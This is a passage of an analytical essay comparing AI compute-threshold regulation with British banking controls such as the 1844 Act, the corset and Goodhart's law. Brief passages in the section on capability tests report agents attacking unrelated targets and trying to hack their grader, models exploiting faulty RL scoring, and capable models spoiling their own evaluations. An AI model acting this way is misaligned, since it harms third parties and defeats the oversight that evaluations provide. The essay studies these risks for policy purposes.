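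Officials would also have to know g, and published estimates range from below 2 to 60. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose instead that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model needed. If a score that once took 10^26 FLOP now took 2.5 × 10^25, the panel would divide the limit by four.

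The proposal depends on the panel hearing about such models. A developer that reaches the old frontier with a quarter of the compute may fall below the threshold, and so may not have to report the run. The models that would show the threshold to be out of date are therefore the most likely to be missing from the official record. Anthropic disclosed its figures voluntarily, and according to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that doing so had a competitive downside. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a large safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. At g = 6, a panel that learned of each advance a year late would need a further sixfold margin.

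### Which developers a lower number covers

The most prominent proposal for a lower American threshold comes from Anthropic, a company it would regulate. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually.

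The duties would be heavier than California's. Covered developers would have to hire independent evaluators and publish a risk report every six months, and the government would gain some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the rules would likely cover.

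Without a test of company size, the same threshold covers far more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 103 to 306 above 10^25, so a threshold one-tenth as high covers a little more than twice as many models. The number of developers grows by less, because one company often has several models. The forecast may be too high, because it relies on public estimates of training compute, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover many more models. Epoch AI had already listed 81 models from 18 countries above that level by April 2024.

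David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects even to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, and that the lower cutoff would burden small developers and favor well-funded laboratories. In October he had argued similarly against a draft bill written by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

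Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered this kind of criticism in August. He said the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, and pointed to the exemptions based on revenue or spending (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

The size test in the June framework protects a start-up whose revenue and research spending are both below the limits, whatever it trains. Four days after Sacks gave his figure of 10^27, Anthropic disclosed that some models that had advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, so he overstated the gap between the cutoff and the frontier for at least one leading company. His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and costs less each year. Many ordinary software companies may one day earn $500 million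 from products that use AI, and almost any of them could then afford to train a model above the threshold. The compute figure would then exclude hardly anyone, and the law's coverage would depend on the revenue test.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

Sacks's argument implies a threshold that rises with the largest models. Kumar and Manning calculated that one such rule, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would apply to a fairly steady number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year through 2028. A small agency could thoroughly examine 15 models a year, but not several hundred.

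A rising threshold suits lawmakers who mainly want to learn about new dangers early, but it stops covering abilities that have already spread. Suppose that training a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon took 10^26 FLOP in one year and 10^25 two years later. A threshold that had meanwhile risen to 10^27 would cover neither the original model nor later ones that needed less compute to gain the same ability.

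The model trained with the most compute may also differ from the most capable one. If one company's largest run took 10^27 FLOP, a tenfold rule would put the threshold at 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt. If officials instead applied the rule to the most capable model, and that model had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24, one-twentieth as high.

A moving threshold is also harder to plan around. A developer might begin a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP expecting the law to apply, then finish it and find that a rival's larger run had raised the threshold above that figure. This weakens one of the main advantages of counting compute, which is that a company knows its duties in advance.

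### Full reserves and Simons's warning

Economists who thought the Act of 1844 had counted too little proposed counting deposits as well. The best-known plan came from a group at the University of Chicago in 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed. It would have required banks to hold cash equal to all the deposits that customers could spend by cheque. Irving Fisher of Yale promoted a version of the plan in *100% Money* (1935).

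Suppose a bank owes its customers $100 in such deposits and holds $10 in cash and $90 in loans. Under Fisher's plan, the government would create $90 of new currency and exchange it for the bank's loans, so that the bank held $100 in cash. The bank could then pay all its depositors even if they asked for cash on the same day. It could no longer create a deposit by making a loan, and lending would pass to companies that first raised the money from investors.

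A full-reserve rule could not have worked without the new government money. In 1891 British deposits were nearly six times the country's stock of notes and coin. If the rule had required gold for each extra pound, banks would have had to cancel most of their deposits or find an impossible amount of gold.

Henry Simons had helped write the Chicago plan, but he doubted it would be enough. In *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936), he warned that fixing the quantity of money might only make the amount of "near moneys" more unstable. A near money is an asset its owner can quickly turn into cash at close to full value, such as a savings account or a company's short-term debt. Simons cited as a precedent the restriction of banknotes, which he presumed had hastened the growth of cheque accounts.

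To illustrate his worry, suppose a business has $1,000 in a full-reserve bank. The bank cannot lend the money, so it has no income from which to pay interest. The business could instead lend the $1,000 to a finance company that promised 3 per cent and repayment on a day's notice, and the finance company would lend it on for a year. If many businesses did this, they would come to treat their claims on finance companies as cash, and in a panic they would all demand repayment, as depositors did in 1847.

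Simons concluded that reform had to reach well beyond banks. In his ideal system, companies would raise money by selling shares, whose holders have no right to repayment, and there would be no short-term debt for people to treat as money. Hardly any government would accept so large a change to private finance. In June 2018, Swiss voters rejected even a plan confined to bank deposits, by about three to one.

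### The corset

Britain tried a wider count between 1973 and 1980. The Bank of England had removed its limits on bank lending in 1971, and banks then competed for large interest-bearing deposits and lent the proceeds. The money supply grew by more than a quarter in a year. In December 1973 the Bank introduced the Supplementary Special Deposits scheme, which bankers called the corset. It set a permitted growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing deposits. A bank whose deposits grew faster had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest.

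The share rose with the size of the excess. Under the bands that applied from late 1974, a bank with a limit of £1,000 million and deposits of £1,060 million would have owed £11.5 million.

| Part of the excess | Amount (£ million) | Share placed with the Bank | Sum placed (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3% of the limit | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Next 2% | 20 | 25% | 5.0 |
| The rest | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

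In the top band, a bank had to attract £200 of deposits to make £100 of new loans. If it paid depositors 12 per cent, each £100 it lent cost it £24 a year in interest, and few borrowers would pay more than that. The corset worked almost like a ceiling, though it was formally a trigger because it didn't forbid any bank to grow.

Banks found that they could serve their customers more cheaply with bills of exchange. A company that wanted to borrow £1 million for three months would draw a bill, and its bank would "accept" it, or guarantee payment. The company then sold the bill to an investor, perhaps another business that would otherwise have put £1 million on deposit. The investor held a safe asset that it could sell at any time, and the bank earned a fee. The bank's deposits did not increase, so the transaction did not count towards the limit.

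Banks and their customers could also avoid the corset through timing and geography. The Bank suspended the corset in February 1975 and used it again from November 1976 to August 1977 and from June 1978 to June 1980. The scheme measured growth from each bank's recent level, so a bank that expected it to return could take in extra deposits beforehand and start from a higher base. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, customers could also hold sterling deposits with banks abroad and borrow from them, outside the scheme's count.

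The scheme ended in June 1980. Banks took much of the bill business back onto their own books, and the main official measure of the money supply, sterling M3, rose by about 5 per cent in July alone, against a government target of 7 to 11 per cent for a whole year. Some of the increase came from companies borrowing to survive a recession, so it overstates the lending that the corset had concealed. But a large part of the earlier slowdown in measured money growth had come from banks moving lending off their books.

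Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, had already described the general problem. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia, he examined why the relations between money, income and interest rates had broken down after the reforms of 1971. He remarked, partly as a joke, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists now call this Goodhart's law. Interest-bearing deposits had been a fair guide to bank lending until the penalty gave banks a reason to keep them low.

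### Adding more to the compute count

Goodhart's law only partly explains what is happening to compute thresholds, because it describes how people respond to a rule, and most algorithmic progress would happen without one. It becomes more relevant as the duties become heavier. A power to block a model's release, as Anthropic proposes, would give a developer near the threshold a much stronger reason to rely on inputs the law doesn't count than California's short report does.

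The American and European rules already count fine-tuning, so a developer cannot escape them by stopping pretraining just below the threshold and doing the rest of the work afterwards. Fine-tuning is easy to include because the same company usually does both stages and records its chip use.

Distillation is harder to count. In the earlier example, a student model used 9 × 10^23 FLOP of its own and learned partly from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26. If the law adds the teacher's whole training run, the student's total rises above 10^26. Smaller models distilled from the student, and all their later descendants, would also carry that total, because it can never fall. After a few generations, a small program that sorts customers' emails could have a higher count than a frontier model trained from scratch. The count would then cover many harmless models, whereas the unadjusted count misses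 capable ones.

Officials could add only part of the teacher's compute. The teacher wrote 2 per cent of the student's training text, and 2 per cent of its compute is 4 × 10^24. Adding the compute used to train the student and write the answers brings the total to about 5 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. The two methods give totals that differ about fortyfold for the same model, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The student's developer may also be unable to calculate the total, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their models. Anthropic's framework instead treats unauthorised distillation as a security problem. Developers would monitor for attempts to copy their models and report them to the government and to one another.

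No count of operations, however broad, includes improvements in algorithms. A law could multiply each run by the developer's algorithmic efficiency and set the threshold in effective compute. Using one figure for the whole industry would only lower the threshold, since multiplying every run by six has the same effect as dividing the limit by six. Treating an efficient company differently from a wasteful one would require a separate figure for each, and officials would have to study closely guarded methods to calculate them. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too uncertain to use this way. If a year's progress could be anywhere between 1-fold and 50-fold, the range given by Ho and his co-authors, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute between 2 × 10^25 and 10^27.

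### Limits on algorithmic research

Some proposals would slow progress in algorithms. The international agreement that Barnett describes would cap training runs and also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, and research into distributed training, which lets many small groups of chips work on one model. He thinks governments would probably need some restriction on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

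The timing matters because nobody can take back a published method. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government could later lift a limit on research, but if it waited to impose one, it could not restore the amount of compute that a dangerous model used to need.

A restriction could be useful without stopping all progress. If it reduced g from 6 to 1.5, the compute needed for a given capability would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold instead of 1.3, which would make a falling threshold much easier to administer.

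Verifying the restriction would be much harder than counting chips. One way to check a data centre is to compare its declared work with the total hours its chips could have run, and show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss this accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and call it difficult even for training runs. Research would be harder to detect because it needs much less compute. If inspectors could account for 99.99 per cent of the work in a centre that performed 10^26 operations, the remaining 10^22 would still be enough to repeat the experiments behind the transformer 250 times. Some of the improvements in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed almost no compute.

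Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective for a wide range of agreements, and note that both have strong precedents. Barnett adds that relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret project might struggle to hide their absence from public work.

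These methods depend on states that may not want to help. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, or to one that refused to let inspectors interview them. A government might also keep inspectors out of its classified laboratories for reasons unrelated to AI. Its rivals could not then confirm that it had no secret programme, even if it had none.

Automation may be a more serious problem. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the algorithmic research, which could speed up progress even if training runs did not grow much. An inspector can interview a scientist but not thousands of copies of a model running on a company's own chips. Barnett thinks restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work, so this approach may be practical only for a limited time.

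### The costs to science

Barnett wants any restriction to be narrow, so that people can still benefit from AI that is not dangerous, but he does not work out its scope. The history of the field suggests that the scope would be hard to define. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. A committee reviewing the paper that year would have had little reason to see it as the basis of nearly every later general-purpose model. Biologists have since used the same kind of network to predict the shapes of proteins. Prohibiting such work because of what it might lead to would also have prevented its use in translation and biology.

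Research on safety can also improve efficiency. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several, grew partly out of efforts to make AI follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. A strict rule against getting more from less compute could have prohibited that work, and a rule that exempted safety research would have given developers a reason to describe other projects as safety research.

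A ban on efficiency research would hurt universities more than the largest companies. Universities cannot afford large training runs, so much of what they contribute is methods that work on a few chips. The ban would stop that work, while the largest companies would keep the chips and secret methods they already had. The ban would also prevent savings in electricity and in the cost of useful models.

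Limiting research would also mean restricting publication, since the limit would achieve little if anyone were free to publish the results. American law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never had access to government files. In 1979 the government used this law to obtain a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A bomb designer still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard, whereas someone who reads about a better training method may already own the chips to use it.

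## Judging capability, companies or individual cases instead

The limit on banknotes stayed in law for the rest of the nineteenth century, but the Bank of England came to control credit mainly through the interest rate it charged. AI regulators could also stop relying on one measured input and instead limit pretraining loss, test what models can do, regulate whole companies, or decide about individual models. A limit on pretraining loss would account for better algorithms but not for reinforcement learning. Tests account for both, but they happen late in development. Rules for whole companies cover research that can't be seen in any single model, though they can miss small developers. Case-by-case decisions lose some of the predictability that makes compute thresholds attractive.

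### From the quantity of notes to the price of credit

Until 1833 the usury laws capped interest at 5 per cent, so when the Bank was already charging that rate, it had to turn customers away if it wanted to lend less. Parliament exempted short-dated bills in 1833, which let the Bank raise its discount rate, or Bank rate, as high as it liked when it was losing gold.

A higher Bank rate restrained credit that the note limit did not cover, without officials having to count deposits or bills. A discount house that might have to borrow from the Bank at 7 per cent would not buy bills that earned 5 per cent. Banks charged more for loans, merchants borrowed less, and lending created fewer new deposits. Foreign investors sent money to London for the higher return, which brought in gold.

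In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued that writers had given the Act of 1844 far more attention than it deserved, and that English credit depended much more on how the Bank managed its reserve. He wanted the Bank to hold a large reserve in quiet times and to lend freely against good security in a panic, at a rate high enough to put off anyone who could manage without the loan. He judged that bankers would take fright if the reserve fell below £10 million, so the Bank should never hold less than about £11 million. He wrote that no calculation could supply that figure, because it depended on what people in the market believed.

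Raising the rate did little if nobody needed to borrow from the Bank. The historian R. S. Sayers explained in *Bank of England Operations, 1890–1914* (1936) how the Bank took money out of the market until somebody had to borrow. Suppose the other banks hold £12 million at the Bank of England and want at least £10 million. If the Bank sells £3 million of government securities, the buyers pay with cheques on those banks, whose balances fall to £9 million. The banks then recall £1 million from the discount houses, which have to borrow it from the Bank at Bank rate.

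The Bank got through the next two major crises without a suspension letter. When the merchant bank Barings nearly failed in 1890, the Governor, William Lidderdale, declined the offer of a letter. He borrowed £3 million in gold from the Bank of France and persuaded other banks to guarantee Barings' debts. In 1907 an American panic drew gold out of London, and a Bank rate of 7 per cent attracted enough from other countries to replace it. It helped that merchants all over the world borrowed and kept money in London. A smaller financial centre might have attracted much less gold at the same rate.

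AI regulators have no equivalent of Bank rate because they do not set a price that every developer must pay for additional capability. They need either a measure that tracks capability more closely than compute does, or people who can use their judgment where measurement isn't possible.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common, temporary ceilings based on pretraining loss and other measurements. The companies would promise not to cross a ceiling until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

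Loss falls whenever pretraining improves, whether through more chips, a better network design or better text. A limit on loss would therefore treat a company that reached a given loss with 5 × 10^25 FLOP the same as a less efficient rival that needed 1.5 × 10^26. thezvi quotes a METR employee who thought loss a much better basis than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

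Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, while o3 owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column applies a hypothetical rule that no model may have a loss below 0.89.

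| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | No |

The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference in loss between them equals more than a year of OpenAI's progress at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2022 to 2025. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

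A loss limit would be a better measure than a compute threshold, but it would have the same kind of gap. Compute thresholds don't count gains from better algorithms. A loss limit would count the gains that come from better pretraining, but not those from reinforcement learning. Companies were already using more reinforcement learning, even with no loss limit to avoid. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

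A limit would also give companies a reason to work around it. Kaplan expects companies that could not improve pretraining to work harder on reinforcement learning, and thinks this could be the more dangerous route. A model that practises on simulated tasks with automatic scoring may learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of these tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

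### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test makes its loss infinite.

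In a subtler version, a developer could make a small adjustment by training GPT-4.5 to give a probability of one in a billion to some symbol that makes up one in a thousand pieces of the test text. Each occurrence would then contribute about 20.7 to the sum, which would raise the average loss by about 0.02, from 0.876 to about 0.896. The imaginary rule would now permit the model, and the developer could reverse the adjustment later with a little more training.

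Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to see whether hidden ability comes back. But they concede that what counts as a trick may be unclear. A company might have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

Larsen and colleagues disagree with Kaplan about how hard it is to compare companies. Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' loss curves but not the loss values, because each company measures loss on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one shared test. Building the test does seem fairly easy, but the third party would also need access to each company's unreleased models and would have to keep the test text out of every company's training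 data.

A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, because companies would keep finding better pretraining methods that they could not use while it held. If efficiency grew sixfold in a year under a fixed limit, a company that broke the agreement, or a thief with a copy of a company's methods, could make a year's progress in one training run. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the delay prevented. They would prefer to restrict pretraining research as well, but research is difficult to inspect.

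How long a loss limit would restrain capability depends on whether reinforcement learning needs ever better pretrained models. If it does, its gains should shrink once pretrained models stop improving, much as bank deposits could not grow far without cash to back them. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that present models are good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then improve its successors despite the limit. No published experiment settles this. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

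### Testing what a model can do

A test of the finished model covers gains from every source, including compute, better algorithms, reinforcement learning and a teacher model's answers. If testers let the model make many attempts, they can also see what extra computation at the time of use would add. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53, and asked in his veto message whether a law should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the message.

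*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Capability is much closer than compute to what ought to attract scrutiny, but it is harder to turn into a legal trigger. A law might impose extra duties on the developer of any model that raised beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 10 to 40 per cent in a controlled trial. If every developer had to run such a trial, it could cost a small company more than its model did. If only developers above a compute threshold had to, the law would again miss dangerous models below it. Officials could reduce the problem by requiring a cheap set of questions for every general-purpose model and a full trial for those that did well.

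Capability tests have a weakness that no test design removes, which is that they can only start once the model exists. A sufficiently capable model can do harm during its own evaluation or spoil the result. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them.

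Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model can complete a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of 500. A tester who tries 50 times has a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.998^50) of seeing it succeed, and will usually report that the model cannot do it. After release, users who together make 2,000 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Users may also have better methods than the tester had, since people keep discovering prompts and tools for years after a model comes out.

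The access testers are given matters as much as the effort they make. A contributor to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's model, inferred that the British government's testers had received only shallow access to it. If so, they might have missed dangerous abilities that the model's refusals hid but that determined users could later draw out. DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down its safety filters.

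A legal trigger makes this worse, because a company that faces expensive duties if it finds an ability has a reason not to look hard. Independent testers with full access would help, but they can only test for abilities they have thought of, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that larger models may have new abilities that evaluations fail to detect. A compute threshold still flags a large new model before anyone knows what to test for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds are not substitutes for one another.

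### Rules for whole companies

Some writers would choose which companies to regulate rather than which models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although those models were plainly at the frontier. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried similarly about laws that assume progress will come from ever larger pretraining runs. The *Framework* adds that "the model" may stop being a useful legal unit. If a company adjusts a model every day using what it learned the day before, training never ends and there is no final total of training compute to compare with a threshold.

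A rule based on a company's total compute or research spending avoids several of these problems. A company that trains ten models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each never exceeds 10^26 in a single run, but it uses 5 × 10^26 in total, not counting experiments. Outsiders can roughly check the total, since Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, for example, already tracks the leading developers' chips.

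Supervising a company can also reveal things that no test of a single model would. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about eleven weeks and interview staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI itself was a large part of the reason for the speedup. METR had an unusual degree of access, but it depended on Anthropic for the data and has received free use of models from AI companies.

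The main argument against company rules is that a company's size can be a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $1 billion would have paid for 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a company could train one very large model and remain far below a research-spending limit of that size. As algorithms improve, companies can achieve the same capability with even smaller budgets. A company might also split its research among several firms, unless the law counts their spending together, as California's test does with revenue. And a retailer that spends heavily on AI to forecast demand could face duties designed for frontier laboratories. Company rules are better suited to discovering new dangers than to controlling capabilities that have already spread.

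### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

Total compute is a poor measure of how fast a company is moving towards more capable models, because the same chips can be used to serve customers instead of for research. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's own figures for all three. The company estimated that in one week of July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute used for research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical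 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how verification might work. A company would record every job on its chips, including the person or program that started it, the chip-hours, and the code and data. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, so that readers could judge whether it had sorted them honestly.

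In their example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities before a deliberate slowdown and 20 per cent afterwards, while the share that serves customers rises to 51 per cent. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

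Unlike a ceiling on single training runs, this cap would cover the small experiments that lead to better algorithms. But it would limit capabilities work to a share of the company's compute rather than a fixed amount. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent reduces that work by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute doubled every year, the work would return to its original size in a little over two years, and the company could speed this up by buying more chips to serve customers.

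Dean and Larsen say their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat. The company could label capabilities work as safety research, or do research on undeclared chips, as British banks moved lending off their books under the corset. They think further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent.

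In 1844 Peel rejected requiring accounts from banks because a failing bank could fill in any form and still hide its condition. To address the equivalent problem in AI, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access much like an employee's, so that they can see the underlying records. He cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the practice among five principles for legislation. Another of the five is a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of building its successors. Embedded evaluators could come to share the assumptions of a company's managers, as bank supervisors can after years in one bank.

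### Designating one model at a time

The letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866 each released the Bank, during one emergency, from a limit that had become too strict. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable freedom to depart from the Act's compute threshold, but the Commission uses it to add duties, by designating a model that the threshold failed to cover.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size and training data, its benchmark scores, how autonomously it can work, and how many people and businesses use it. These criteria make some difficult cases easier to decide. If tests showed that the distilled student model in the earlier example matched the most advanced models, the Commission could designate it without deciding how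 much of the teacher's compute to count.

Victorian ministers had better information than the Commission does. The Chancellor could see the Bank's reserve in pounds, and the same remedy worked each time. The Commission has to find out whether a model below the threshold is dangerous, often from evidence that the developer holds. It can request the technical documentation that providers must keep, but this helps only if officials know which providers to ask.

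Designation should have a better effect on behaviour than the letters, which made bankers less careful. A developer that expects the Commission to act against dangerous models of any size has more reason to test its own, provided the Commission uses the power often enough to make the threat believable.

Case-by-case designation is less predictable than a compute threshold. A developer cannot know in advance whether officials will designate its model, so it may delay a European release or spend money on precautions it turns out not to need. Discretion also lets officials go easy on a national champion or pursue an unpopular foreign company, which a fixed number makes somewhat harder. The Commission could make its decisions easier to foresee by publishing the test results that would normally lead to a designation. Developers would then have a new number to stay below, but it would track the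 danger more closely than compute does.

A suspension letter took effect at once for the whole market, but a designation covers only one model and needs evidence that can survive a court challenge. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, other developers will by then need less than half the compute to match the designated model, and the Commission will have to designate each of their models separately.
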